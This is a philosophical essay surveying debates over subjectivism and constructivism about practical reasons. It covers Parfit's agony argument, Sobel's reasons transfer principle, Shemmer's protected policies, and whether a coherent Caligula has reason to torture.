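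Guardo accepts most of this argument but notices a gap in it. It would be very unwelcome to learn that most of our judgments about reasons are wrong, but that doesn't show that they aren't.

Street allows an exception to the contingency of reasons. She thinks that every agent is committed to constructivism itself, whatever else the agent values. She needs this exception to answer an objection. A realist judges that some reasons hold whatever anyone thinks, and this judgment might withstand scrutiny from his other judgments. If it did, Street's own test would support realism. She replies in *Objectivity and Truth* that the judgment can't withstand scrutiny, because the realist can ask where his values came from, and the evolutionary argument will then lead him to constructivism.

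Guardo tries to refute this with another eccentric. Street thinks that reasons for belief, like reasons for action, depend on a person's own standards. Guardo therefore imagines Shannon, who usually accepts whatever her other beliefs make very likely, but not if the conclusion would make her severely depressed. Concluding that most of her values are mistaken would do that, so her own standards don't require her to conclude it. She may also see no reason to prefer simpler scientific hypotheses. Despite these peculiar standards, she clearly still has beliefs.

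If Shannon is possible, Street's evolutionary argument fails by Shannon's standards, and a coherent agent doesn't even have to accept constructivism. Guardo thinks this shouldn't trouble Street much, because actual realists accept the ordinary standards of evidence her argument relies on.

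## 2011 to 2020: Parfit's agony argument and the replies to it

Street denies that everyone has a reason to avoid intense suffering. Parfit could hardly believe that anyone would deny this, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he made it the basis of his main argument against subjectivism. Imagine a woman who knows that some event will put her in agony next month. She has deliberated ideally and still has no desire to avoid the agony, and avoiding it would not serve anything else she now wants. The argument runs roughly as follows:

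1. Such a woman is possible.
2. Subjective theories hold that all of a person's reasons for acting depend on what would fulfil that person's present desires, either the actual ones or those the person would have after ideal deliberation.
3. So subjective theories imply that she has no reason to avoid the agony.
4. But she does have a reason, because the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it.
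5. So subjective theories are false.

Sobel notes in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that Parfit had three arguments against subjectivism and called only the agony argument "decisive". Critics had more often objected that subjectivism implies that some wicked people have no reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that implication, but it is harder to accept that someone has no reason to avoid agony.

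### A smoker who doesn't care about her future

Ten years earlier, Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, had described a smoker who does not care about her more distant future and still wouldn't after informed deliberation. On the desire-based theories he was attacking, she has no reason to stop smoking. If she gets lung cancer, it will frustrate many strong desires, but she doesn't have those desires yet. He also imagined someone who accepts agony tomorrow to escape mild pain today. Desire-based theories can't treat the difference between agony and mild pain as a reason to choose the mild pain, because that difference is not a fact about what this person now wants.

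Parfit thought these theories went wrong mainly about our reasons for *wanting* things. On these theories, you can have a reason to want a medicine because it will have effects that you want, but you can't have a reason to want something for its own sake because of what it is like. That reason would have to come from a desire, and wanting something is not a reason to want it.

Hume described a man who exercises to stay healthy, and who wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. Hume said the man could give no further reason for hating pain, since something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit replied that Hume should have written "desired", because to call something desirable is to say that it has features that give us reasons to want it, and Hume denied that there are any such reasons. Parfit concluded that desire-based theories are "built on sand", since on these theories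 every chain of reasons ends in a desire that the person has no reason to have.

Sobel answers that Parfit's own theory has a similar foundation. Parfit thought that we have no reason to like or dislike a taste such as chocolate, but that people who like it have a reason to eat some. So he can't appeal to a general rule that a state of mind gives us reasons only if we have a reason to be in it.

### Why the woman has to deliberate ideally

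If the woman didn't know about the agony, or hadn't imagined what it would be like, a subjectivist could say that she has a reason to avoid it now because she would want to avoid it if she were better informed. Parfit rules out this answer by stipulating that she has already deliberated ideally.

Parfit distinguished what people have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, though you have no reason to jump. By stipulation, the woman has no false beliefs, so if she has a reason to avoid the agony, she can't excuse disregarding it by saying she didn't know the facts.

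The woman in Parfit's agony argument is less strange than the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. That man prefers agony on a future Tuesday to mild pain on another day, and Parfit had to argue that this preference was arbitrary. The woman need not have any odd preference between days. She only lacks the desire to avoid future agony, and Parfit asks what she has reason to do, not whether she is coherent. He can therefore grant Street that an agent like her makes no mistake by her own standards.

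### The all-or-none argument

*On What Matters* also contains an argument about someone who has a terrible desire instead of lacking a sensible one. Suppose that, after ideal deliberation, a man wants to be in agony for its own sake. He won't enjoy it, he isn't punishing himself, and it won't help him to get anything else he wants. Parfit's all-or-none argument is roughly this:

1. If the desires people have after ideal deliberation give them reasons, they do so whatever the desires are for.
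2. So this man would have a reason to put himself in agony.
3. He has no such reason.
4. So no desires give anyone reasons.

This conclusion goes further than the agony argument's. If the woman has a reason to avoid her agony, some reasons don't depend on present desires, but others still might. The all-or-none argument would also show that your preference for chocolate ice cream gives you no reason to order it.

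A subjectivist has to accept the first step, because subjectivism allows only procedural tests and the man has passed them all. But non-subjectivists can reject it. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Heathwood mentions a hybrid view on which some reasons come from desires and others from objective values. Its defenders could say that desires give us reasons except when their objects are bad. Your preference for chocolate would then give you a reason, but the man's desire for agony would not give him one. So the argument threatens subjectivism without showing that desires never give us reasons.

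Parfit would say you have a reason to order chocolate because you will enjoy it. But if enjoying something involves wanting it, he may have to rely on desires after all.

### Could anyone foresee agony and not care?

One way to resist the agony argument is to deny that the woman is possible. People who neglect their future usually don't imagine it properly. Sidgwick described the future pain they neglect as foreseen but not felt in advance, and Sobel agrees that an accurate and lasting impression of the agony would change most people's minds.

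However, the argument needs only one possible exception. Someone can believe that he is heading for hell and do nothing about it. Sidgwick thought that vivid foresight would not make everyone care about their future suffering, and Sobel grants this. Even if it made every human being care, some other kind of agent might understand what was coming and still not care. A theory of what makes anything a reason should apply to that agent too.

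Subjectivists could instead say that people count as deliberating ideally only if they care about their future agony. They would then need to show that this requirement is procedural, as with "thinking clearly".

### Is disliking a pain the same as wanting it to stop?

A different reply starts from what agony is. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, set out a dilemma for philosophers who explain our reasons by pleasure and pain instead of desire. They might say that pleasure is a particular feeling, like pins and needles, which someone could have without wanting it. But then it is unclear why a person who didn't like the feeling would have any reason to seek it. If they instead say that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it for how it feels, desires are already part of their explanation.

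Heathwood supports the second account with everyday examples. Fingernails on a chalkboard sound awful to many people but don't bother others, and it would be strange to say that either group is wrong about how unpleasant the sound is. A perfume that seemed pleasant at first can become sickening after a while. Sometimes the smell seems to stay the same, but we have stopped wanting to smell it.

Parfit accepted part of this. In the 2009 draft of his book that Sobel discusses, he wrote that the bad thing about pain is being in the state of having a sensation one dislikes, not the sensation itself. But he denied that dislikes are desires. If you want to stop having a sensation you dislike, you get what you want if the sensation goes away or if you stop disliking it, but nothing could fulfil the dislike itself. You can also want to avoid a future pain, though you can't yet dislike how it feels.

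Sobel replies that these contrasts show only that disliking a sensation differs from the desire not to be in a state one dislikes. The dislike could still be another kind of desire. After all, no single glass fulfils a lasting preference for one whisky over another. It is also hard to see how someone could like chocolate more than vanilla without preferring the experience of tasting chocolate. Roger Crisp suggested that someone who had never felt serious pain might briefly want it for its novelty, without enjoying it. Sobel answers that this person wants the pain because it is new, not because of how it feels.

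Heathwood agrees with Sobel that pleasure involves desire, and with Parfit that desires don't give us reasons. He thinks our reason to seek pleasure comes from the whole state of having an experience while wanting it, and the desire is only one part of that state. He compares this with knowledge. You can't know something unless it is true, but even if knowledge is worth having, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make things true.

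Sobel finds it hard to see how Heathwood's view differs from subjectivism. Two people can have the same experience, and on Heathwood's view only the one who wants it has a reason to seek it. Heathwood also admits that nothing about the experience itself makes it right or wrong to want it, so the desire alone seems to provide the reason.

Sobel seems right about this, but his point doesn't yet answer the agony argument. The woman will desperately want the agony to stop once it has begun, but she has no present desire to avoid it, and only present desires count under Parfit's second premise.

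### How a future desire could give someone a reason now

Sobel's main reply is that subjectivists can reject that premise. He proposes what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to make it easier to get. Applied to the woman, it works like this:

1. When the agony comes, she will strongly want to be free of it.
2. So she will then have a reason, based on her own desire, to be free of it.
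3. So she has a reason now to take steps that will keep her free of it.

Parfit agreed that subjectivists could explain the reason in step 2, but said they could not let future desires give us reasons now. Sobel objects that Parfit stipulated this without arguing for it. He suspects Parfit was thinking of Williams, who held that a person can have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could motivate them to do it. A desire the woman doesn't have yet can't explain what she does today.

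Heathwood supplies the missing argument by claiming that the main reasons for accepting a desire-based theory all tie a person's present reasons to present motives. One is Williams's claim that reasons must be able to explain what people do. Another is that anyone who understands a real reason must be moved by it at least somewhat. A third is that "she has a reason to quit" seems to mean that she would want to quit if she deliberated well. A fourth is that subjectivists can explain the pull of a reason as simply the pull of a desire. None of these supports saying that the smoker has a reason to quit based on desires that she doesn't have and couldn't reason her way to. Saying that she has a reason to quit regardless of what she now cares about sounds like realism.

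Sobel replies that if caring about your later concerns is part of sound deliberation, then anyone who deliberates soundly will be motivated by them, which meets Williams's requirement. Korsgaard had already argued against Williams that we have to decide what sound deliberation includes before we can ask what it would motivate people to do. Sobel also thinks that subjectivists should give up the requirement. You may have a reason to look something up, but your fully informed self has no motive to look because it already knows the answer. The better theory bases your reasons on what your informed self would want *you* to do.

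Heathwood concedes that his point doesn't affect subjectivists who rely on none of the four arguments. They have at least one other argument, Sobel's favorite, which appeals to matters of taste. When you order ice cream, you are choosing something you will eat a few minutes later. If you suddenly stopped liking chocolate as the bowl arrived, your earlier preference would seem to have been a poor guide to what you had reason to order. This suggests that your desires at the time of eating matter. The example therefore fits a theory that counts future desires at least as well as one that doesn't.

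### Is the transfer principle procedural?

A requirement to care about agony because agony is bad would be substantive. Sobel says his principle is different because it applies only if a person comes to care about something for no reason. It then requires the person to take that concern into account ahead of time, whether it is for chess or for counting grass. Parfit suggested to him that a procedural rule may govern what goes into deliberation but not what comes out. Sobel replies that subjectivists have always required preferences to be transitive, and that this is also a rule about what comes out.

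If critics still refuse to call the resulting theory subjectivist, Sobel would give up the name. The theory says that all our reasons ultimately derive from concerns we had no reason to have, and Parfit's argument doesn't show that this is false.

In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020), himself a subjectivist, rejects the principle. He thinks subjectivists must justify every norm, including norms of rationality, by what the agent cares about. Sobel justifies the principle by arguing that following it serves the agent's concerns. But it serves her *future* concerns, and whether those should matter to her now is what he and Shemmer disagree about.

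Sobel can appeal to the fact that people last through time. He says that if a creature existed only for a moment, only its concerns at that moment would matter to it. A person's later concerns are as much her own as her present ones, whereas other people's concerns are not. Sobel uses this difference to answer Thomas Nagel's suggestion that anyone who has to care about their own future must, for the same reason, care about everybody. Shemmer is unconvinced. He replies that his birthday in ten years will be his own, but that this gives him no reason to celebrate it today.

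That comparison seems a little unfair, since the principle tells the woman to prepare for what she will want, not to scream in advance. People sensibly prepare in this way when they book restaurants for future birthdays. Still, Shemmer is right that the fact that a desire is hers doesn't settle when it should count. A follower of Street can consistently say that it counts only when the woman has it.

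### Which desires count, and how much?

If desires at other times matter, past ones might seem to matter too. A child may long to drive a fire truck when he is 50, but if he has lost interest by then, he surely has no reason to do it. Sobel answers that perhaps a desire gives an ultimate reason only when it is for something at the time one has the desire. On this view, the child's desire never gave a reason that could carry over, because it was about a distant time. Shemmer objects that this restriction is ad hoc, and that most of what we want for its own sake, such as going dancing tonight, lies in the future.

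He also asks how much future reasons should weigh. If agony in sixty years counts as much as agony now, almost everyone is irrational, since hardly anyone treats them equally. If it counts for less, it is hard to say why it should count for half as much and not two-thirds. A believer in temporal neutrality would accept that almost everyone is irrational, but Shemmer thinks that people who discount their future don't generally seem irrational to us.

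Eden Lin studied a harder problem in a 2020 paper. Futurist subjectivism bases reasons for present actions on present or future desires (Lin 2021, in *Philosopher Spotlight*). But what you will want later can depend on what you do now, so its defenders have to specify which of your possible future desires count.

The agony case already raises this problem. Suppose the woman can take a pill that prevents the agony, so that she never has a desire to be out of it. Compare a drug that would give her a strong craving to count blades of grass, in a town with plenty of grass. The table sets out four simple rules a futurist might adopt.

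| Which future desires count? | The pill that prevents agony | The drug that creates a craving |
|---|---|---|
| Only those she will in fact have | If she takes the pill, no future desire gave her a reason to take it | If she won't take the drug, the craving doesn't count |
| All those she would have on any option | She has a reason to take it | She has a reason to look for good lawns now, even if she will never take the drug |
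| Judge each option by the desires she would satisfy or frustrate if she chose it | She has a reason to take it | She has a reason to take the drug, just to have a craving to satisfy |
| Judge each option only by the desires it would leave frustrated | She has a reason to take it | She has no reason to take the drug |

The last rule gives the best answers here, but it has trouble with pleasure. If you would love a piece of music once you heard it but don't want to hear it now, the rule gives you no reason to go to the concert. It also favors a life with no desires over a happy life with a few disappointments.

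In a talk at the London School of Economics, *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, Lin (2017) argued that subjectivists could answer Parfit by appealing to future desires only if they accepted an otherwise implausible view about which future desires count. He is more favorable in his 2020 paper, where he says that the futurist theory has significant advantages over one limited to present desires and proposes a solution to the problem. He extends this solution to theories about idealized desires, many of which face a similar difficulty. Lin rejects subjectivism about well-being, but in the 2020 paper he aims to find out how good a futurist theory of reasons could be.

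### A desire one foresees and now rejects

Suppose a nurse learns that a brain disease will make her cruel, so that next year she will want to hurt her patients. The thought horrifies her today. Sobel's principle, applied without exceptions, implies that she has a reason to keep a job that will give her access to helpless people. Her present concern for patients may outweigh this reason, but it seems wrong that she has such a reason at all. If future desires count in proportion to their strength, and she will be cruel for many years, her present concern might not outweigh the reason.

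Sobel admits that such cases are difficult and need more discussion. One might restrict the principle so that a future desire doesn't count if the person's present values oppose it. The nurse would then have no reason to help the cruel woman she will become. But suppose she also thinks that this woman deserves to suffer, and is glad to learn that the disease will eventually cause that woman agony. Her present values now oppose her future desire for relief, so the restricted principle gives her no reason to prevent the agony, though Parfit would insist that she has one.

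Subjectivists could answer Parfit by holding that only reasons to avoid agony carry over from the future. Sobel mentions this possibility, but thinks that if such a principle were true, something more general would explain it. The principle also looks substantive, because it singles out agony from everything else a person might want to avoid. A realist can give the intuitive verdict in both cases by saying that agony is worth preventing and cruelty isn't worth assisting.

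A subjectivist who already accepts that Caligula has reasons to torture might accept the nurse's reason too. But the nurse's reason is harder to accept in one way, because Caligula's reasons at least come from something he cares about when he acts.

Shemmer tests the principle with a milder example. He imagines that he will lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. He doesn't disapprove of that life, but it doesn't attract him, and he doubts that he must start working toward it today. This example seems less damaging to the principle, because it wouldn't be absurd to say that he has a weak reason to save some money.

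### Shemmer's protected policies

Shemmer's own theory, Future Looking Subjectivism, bases all reasons on present desires. He still tries to explain why we often feel that we should look after our future whatever we want at the moment. He argues that temptation and social pressure make people misjudge how much they care about their future. For example, Ilya plans a two-week road trip and expects his friends to urge him to speed. He knows that in the car he will underrate how much his future safety matters to him, and that thinking it over there won't help, because his sense of what he values will be distorted.

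So Ilya adopts a policy of treating his future reasons as present ones, and protects it as a constitution protects certain laws. If overturning a law takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote to overturn it has three-quarters of its usual force. Similarly, Ilya gives less weight to any desire that conflicts with the policy, even when he is deciding whether to keep it. He has good reason to do this if it makes him more likely to act on what he really cares about.

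This is a plausible account of people like Ilya, but it doesn't give Parfit's woman a reason, because she is right that she doesn't care about next month's agony. Shemmer accepts this result. He thinks future agony gives present reasons to some people but not others, and that Parfit and Sobel are both wrong to assume it always does.

### Accepting that the woman has no reason

Shemmer reports that Street gives the same verdict on the woman. In Street's view, nearly everyone has a reason to avoid agony, because nearly everyone wants to avoid future pain or at least wants their future to go well, and we overgeneralize from our own case. Street thinks that if we could really imagine a consistent person who didn't care, we would stop believing that this person had a reason to avoid agony.

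Parfit answered that agony obviously gives everyone a reason to avoid it, simply because of what it is like. That is only an appeal to intuition, but so is Street's prediction about what we would think after imagining the woman in detail. The prediction also seems doubtful, because the details would include what the agony is like and how much the woman will want it to stop, and these are the facts that make people think she has a reason to avoid it.

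### Smith and Parfit on what comes first

Parfit thought that nobody could explain what a reason is in other terms. We can say that a reason "counts in favour of" something, but he thought this phrase just meant "is a reason for". He then used reasons to explain other concepts, such as rationality. In his view, people are rational when they respond to reasons, or to what would be reasons if their beliefs were true.

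Michael Smith objected to this order of explanation. He starts with coherence and other standards of good reasoning and uses them to explain what reasons people have. In a 2009 article on Parfit's views, he argued that people who are indifferent to future Tuesdays draw an arbitrary distinction, which makes their desires less unified. He could say the same about the woman if she minds present agony but not future agony. An ideal deliberator would not draw such a distinction, so Smith could conclude that the woman has a reason to avoid future agony without assuming that agony gives people reasons.

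Parfit replied that Smith had assumed realism without noticing. He said a preference is arbitrary when no fact about its objects gives us a reason for it. If we call it arbitrary to care less about a pain because it is on a Tuesday, but not because it is milder, we have to say that mildness gives us a reason and Tuesdays don't. Sobel thinks this reply begs the question, because the woman could have a reason given by a fact about the agony, perhaps that she will want it to end, even if realism is false.

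Parfit seems right that unity alone can't show which distinctions are arbitrary. A woman who cares only about the present could have perfectly unified desires. But Smith's challenge remains serious, because Parfit has to treat it as a basic truth that agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it. We can say more about reasons for belief. A suspect's fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe that the suspect held it because they make that belief more likely to be true. Nothing as clear as truth seems to play this role for what we want for its own sake.

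### Which forms of subjectivism survive

If everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, then Parfit's argument refutes theories that count only present desires. It does not refute the broader claim that all our reasons come from what we want at some time or other. The forms of subjectivism compare as follows:

| Theory | Does the indifferent woman have a reason to avoid the agony? | Does the nurse have a reason to help her cruel future self? | Main cost |
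|---|---|---|---|
| Only present desires count (Street) | No | No | Denies that everyone has a reason to avoid agony |
| Only present desires count, but some policies have protection (Shemmer) | No | No | The same, though it explains why most people should look after their future |
| Future desires count too (Sobel's principle without exceptions) | Yes | Yes | Gives people reasons to serve desires that horrify them |
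| Future desires count unless present values oppose them | Yes | No | Gives no reason to avoid agony to someone who thinks her future self deserves it |

Subjectivists who count future desires also have to do without most of the traditional arguments for subjectivism and say which possible futures matter. These drawbacks seem worth accepting for a subjectivist who agrees with Parfit about the woman. But counting future desires doesn't help with Caligula, who may never stop wanting other people to suffer.

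## 2009 to today: when does accepting the eccentric refute the theory?

Critics can turn Street's verdict on Caligula into a short argument against her theory:

1. If Humean constructivism is true, a coherent Caligula has most reason to torture people.
2. He does not have most reason to torture people.
3. So Humean constructivism is false.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a reductio. Street accepts its first premise, but she thinks there are good independent grounds for believing the theory, so she concludes that Caligula does have most reason to torture.

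Both inferences are valid. Logic only forbids accepting the theory while rejecting what it implies. Likewise, you can't consistently be more confident in a theory than in something it implies. If you are 95% sure that Caligula doesn't have most reason to torture, you can be at most 5% confident in Humean constructivism. If you are 70% confident in Humean constructivism, you must be at least 70% confident that he does. Both positions are consistent, so we need some other way to choose between them.

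### How strong is the intuition?

Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends accepting that a fully coherent Caligula would not be mistaken. He suggests that we judge Caligula mistaken partly because we expect him to be inconsistent. When people argue about values, they mostly look for inconsistencies in each other's views, and they usually find some. If we fully believed that Caligula had none, we might be less sure that he was mistaken. Barros admits that nobody has tested this, and he expects that some of our reaction would remain even then.

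He also cites experiments in which participants often denied that at least one side in a moral disagreement had to be wrong. In one study, they were more willing to deny this when the two sides came from more distant cultures, and Caligula's culture is very distant from ours. But a large minority still thought one side had to be wrong, and the participants were judging other people's disagreements, not their own. None of the studies Barros describes included a perfectly coherent torturer.

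A realist can reply that the intuition comes from what torture is like for the victims, and that Caligula's consistency doesn't make it better for them. This may be why imagining an eccentric in detail helps Street more in some cases than in others. In a passage quoted in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, she imagines telling Gibbard's anorexic "Go for it" after long talks have confirmed that the woman is consistent and well informed. Some readers may come to agree, since the woman is choosing for herself. It is much harder to imagine saying it to Caligula, and a critic needs only one verdict that still seems false after we have imagined the case in full.

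Surveys of philosophers don't settle much either. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 philosophers who answered a question about moral realism in 2020 accepted or leaned toward realism, and 26% anti-realism. On a separate question about the nature of morality, 21% of 1,024 favored constructivism. On practical reason, 39% of 888 favored an Aristotelian view, 31% a Humean one and 19% a Kantian one.

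None of these questions was about Caligula's reasons. A moral realist can think that torture is wrong for everyone and still doubt that Caligula has a reason to care, and "constructivism" covers Korsgaard as well as Street. A forum commenter who has studied how the public understands such questions is confident that philosophers also interpreted the survey's questions in different ways (*I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”*). Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 23% of the philosophers they invited completed the survey (1,785 of 7,685). They don't present the results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on it.

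### Irrational, without a reason, or wicked?

People who recoil from Caligula may be thinking that he is irrational, that he has no good reason to torture, or that he is wicked. The reductio requires the second judgment, that he has no good reason to torture. Parfit and Chappell agree with Street that an agent like Caligula makes no procedural mistake. Street can also agree that he is wicked, because she distinguishes moral reasons from what someone has most reason to do overall. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) infers from Street's theory that Caligula's conduct would be right, but Street can deny that it would be morally right.

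However, this distinction creates a difficulty, which a reader calling himself Angra Mainyu raised in the comments on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*. It seems that Caligula would be a bad man whatever anybody valued. If so, at least one moral fact doesn't depend on anyone's values, but Street's evolutionary argument was supposed to show that there are no such facts. She could answer that we call Caligula wicked by our own standards, which we can apply even to an imaginary world where nobody shares them.

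Realists can also doubt that someone can be wicked without having any reason to act differently. We don't call a shark wicked, presumably because it can't understand why it should leave swimmers alone. If his prisoners' pain gives Caligula no reason to stop, he starts to seem no more wicked than the shark.

Barros tries to explain how we could still blame Caligula. Bernard Williams thought that blame can work by appealing to a person's wish for other people's respect, but Caligula has no such wish. So Barros turns to what the philosopher Elinor Mason calls detached blame, which shows the rest of the community what we stand for without trying to get through to the person blamed. He adds P. F. Strawson's point that we can fight or even negotiate with someone we have stopped trying to reason with. This is a believable description of how people would treat Caligula, but realists would treat him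 the same way, so it doesn't settle whether he has a reason to stop. Mason's own account also assumes an objective moral standard, which Barros has to do without.

Barros also wants to show that we really disagree with Caligula. If "wrong" worked like "today", which refers to a different day depending on when it is said, Caligula could say that torture isn't wrong and we could say that it is without contradicting each other. Barros prefers a view called non-indexical contextualism, on which we and Caligula are talking about the same claim, but the truth of what each person says depends on that person's standards, so neither side has to be at fault. Paul Boghossian objected to views of this kind, arguing that if I think torture is wrong, I have to think that anyone who denies it is mistaken. Barros replies that I can call Caligula's claim false and still grant that it is accurate by his standards.

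This helps with claims about what is wrong, but not with the claim in the reductio. On Street's theory, Caligula's own standards determine what he has reason to do, whoever is talking about him. So the theory still implies that a critic who says he doesn't have most reason to torture is mistaken, and most critics will find that as hard to believe as before.

### Does evolution explain the intuition away?

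Street's 2006 "Darwinian dilemma" argument against realism offers another way to weaken the intuition. She argues that realists must either treat any match between our values and independent truths about reasons as luck, or claim that natural selection favored ancestors who could recognize those truths. But she thinks there is a simpler explanation of how our values evolved.

Applied to Caligula, the argument would be that groups cooperated better when their members hated cruelty to one another. We would then feel that he must be mistaken whether or not he was, so the feeling would be poor evidence that he was.

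Even if this is right, it only removes support for the second premise of the reductio and doesn't show that the premise is false. It also explains some attitudes better than others. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, agrees with Street that morality probably began as a solution to problems of cooperation within groups. But people later extended moral concern to strangers, future generations and animals, often despite an older hostility to outsiders. A realist could say that they were getting better at recognizing reasons. Maclure thinks political struggles explain most of the change.

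Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, gives a more technical reply. He asked the editors of a handbook on moral realism for the best objections to it, and Street's 2006 article was one of the two works they chose. Street defines realism as the view that at least some evaluative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Williamson argues roughly as follows:

1. Two sentences state the same fact if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances.
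2. So all necessary truths state the same fact.
3. If torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, the fact that it is wrong is therefore the same as the fact that 7 is prime.
4. The fact that 7 is prime doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.
5. So if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, realism as Street defines it is true.

Many philosophers would reject the first step, because the two sentences seem to be about different things. Williamson compares them to "furze" and "gorse", which someone could learn without realizing that both words name the same plant. But even if his argument works, it assumes that torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, and he deliberately leaves aside how we know such things, which is the part of Street's dilemma that worries many realists.

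Williamson also points out that some values are "parochial". Catching an impala is good for the leopard and bad for the impala, and neither animal's attitude has to be mistaken. These are facts about the animals' needs, so they don't depend on what anyone thinks. This kind of realism is easy to defend, but it doesn't support the reductio. If Caligula's word for "reason" referred to something of interest only to him, and ours to something of interest only to us, we would be talking about different things and couldn't accuse him of a mistake.

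His last point is more useful to critics of Street. Human beings also began with a limited and biased picture of the physical world, yet they still discovered universal laws of physics. Careful reflection might correct our moral starting points too, and Williamson sees nothing in evolution that limits how far this could go. But physicists can test their theories by experiment, whereas moral philosophers mostly test intuitions against other intuitions with a similar history. So the comparison shows that correction is possible but gives us little reason to think it has happened.

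### A mistake Caligula could never discover

Realists also have to accept the awkward conclusion that if Caligula is wrong about what he has reason to do, he could not discover his mistake by reasoning from his own values, since he already reasons perfectly and knows all the ordinary facts. If he asked what he had overlooked, a realist could only repeat that suffering is bad.

Realists can answer that people sometimes make mistakes they have no way of discovering. Guardo's imaginary believer Shannon won't draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. Suppose her test results show she has a fatal illness, and she goes on believing she is healthy. Her belief is false even if she is following her own standards perfectly. Street can agree that it is false, even though she thinks Shannon's reasons for belief depend on Shannon's standards. The realist says Caligula is similarly wrong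 about his reasons.

The comparison only partly succeeds. Shannon's illness makes her belief false and will kill her whatever she thinks. A realist would say that the prisoners' suffering makes Caligula wrong, but Caligula already knows all about their suffering. He denies that it gives him a reason to stop, and it is harder to say what would make that denial false.

Williamson's reply to another critic of realism, Jonas Olson, may make Caligula's mistake less mysterious. Olson finds it strange that anything could count in favor of an action regardless of anyone's aims. Williamson answers that if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, "torturing for fun" and "wrongly torturing for fun" describe the same thing. On this view, Caligula is more like someone who knows what gorse looks like but denies that it is furze than someone who fails to detect an extra feature of the world. The comparison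 is imperfect, because a botanist could correct that person but nobody could correct Caligula.

It seems easier to accept that some people are wrong and can't be persuaded than that Caligula has most reason to torture. Most of us already believe that some people we know are wrong and can't be persuaded. So I expect the reductio to succeed if realists can explain how creatures with our evolutionary history could know about reasons that don't depend on anyone's values. If they can't, they have little support for their confidence that Caligula is mistaken.

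### Ordinary people with conflicting judgments

Some objections to Street's theory don't depend on horror at Caligula. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that critics often accuse constructivism of giving people both too many reasons and too few. Caligula has a reason to torture, which they think he shouldn't have. Someone who could save a drowning child without sacrifice may have no reason to do so, if nothing he values supports it. Street has to accept this second verdict too, and it can apply to a man who is merely indifferent, not monstrous.

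The paper's own objection concerns incoherent people. Suppose you think you ought to have lunch, and a café offers soup and salad. You judge that you should order the soup instead of the salad, but you also judge the reverse, although you know you can't have both. Street thinks people who hold such plainly conflicting judgments aren't really making either of them. But on her theory, your reasons come from your judgments, so you seem to have no reason to choose either dish, even though both are cheap, filling and nice.

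*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* considers several ways out:

- **Let the deeper judgment win.** Street uses this rule for the woman whose chili contains peanuts, but here neither judgment is deeper than the other.
- **Start from your judgment that you ought to have lunch.** Street holds that this gives you a reason to take any *necessary* means. Soup isn't necessary, because you could have the salad.
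- **Count sufficient means too.** You would then have a reason to eat the soup. But killing yourself would also put an end to your hunger, so you would have some reason to do that, even if you firmly judge that you have none.
- **Make an exception for means you judge you have no reason to take.** If Street allowed the same exception for necessary means, the traveler who has to get to Rome could escape her reason to fly just by denying that she had one.

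Street can still say that you have a reason to have either the soup or the salad, since you need one or the other to have lunch. That makes the result less damaging, but it is still odd that nothing counts in favor of the soup in particular. Street also can't respond as she does to the eccentrics, by asking us to imagine you in more detail, because more detail would only make it clearer how confused you are.

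Greif finds a related problem in the rule that stronger values take priority. Street wants every rule in her theory to follow from what valuing is, so that anyone who broke one wouldn't be valuing anything. Greif imagines a smoker who cares more about a long life than about smoking, but starts from his love of smoking and concludes that he needn't live long. He is reasoning badly, but he obviously still values things. So the priority rule seems to be an additional claim about how people ought to reason.

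These difficulties don't arise for Caligula, because he has only one ultimate aim. Street's theory is therefore clearest about the agents whose reasons are hardest to accept, and harder to apply to ordinary people, whose values conflict.

### Mistakes, changes of mind and regret

Greif also doubts that Street can always distinguish a mistake from a change of values. Suppose a man's plans for his seventies give him strong reason to stop smoking. He knows this, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. Street would like to say that the man is undervaluing his health by his own standards. But perhaps he now cares less about his health, in which case he isn't making a mistake. This seems to be mainly a problem of evidence. If he is still saving to go sailing when he is 75, he probably hasn't given up his plans.

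Greif's objection about regret is harder to answer. A former member of the Ku Klux Klan deeply regrets having joined. He learned no new facts before he left, and none of his earlier values counted decisively against joining. On Street's theory, he had no conclusive reason to stay out at the time, so he is wrong if he now thinks he did. Similarly, a reformed Caligula could be horrified that he had tortured people, but he would have to admit that he had most reason to do it at the time.

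Street could say that a reformed person is right to condemn his past actions by his present values. Greif considers a similar reply and objects that it makes regret about the person's present values, when regret seems to be about the past. This objection may be hasty, since a person can judge past actions by present standards. But many reformed people also believe they had good reason to act differently all along, and Street would have to say they are mistaken.

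Greif's last objection is that, on Street's theory, people's mistakes can change what they have reason to do. Suppose a bad argument convinces a doctor that her patients' pain doesn't matter, and she stops caring about it. If none of her remaining values supports caring, she no longer has a reason to relieve it. A series of such errors could turn a decent person into a coherent Caligula, who would then have as much reason to pursue his aims as if he had always had them. Street could reply that everyone's values have a messy history, and that natural selection isn't a process of good reasoning either, but it is still uncomfortable that mistakes can remove a reason.

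### Does every standpoint lead to constructivism?

Street could break the tie by showing that realists' own standards commit them to constructivism. Realists would then have to give up the second premise of the reductio, however obvious it seemed. Street thinks that every possible agent is committed to constructivism, but Guardo's example of Shannon counts against this, because Shannon's standards for belief don't require her to accept the Darwinian dilemma.

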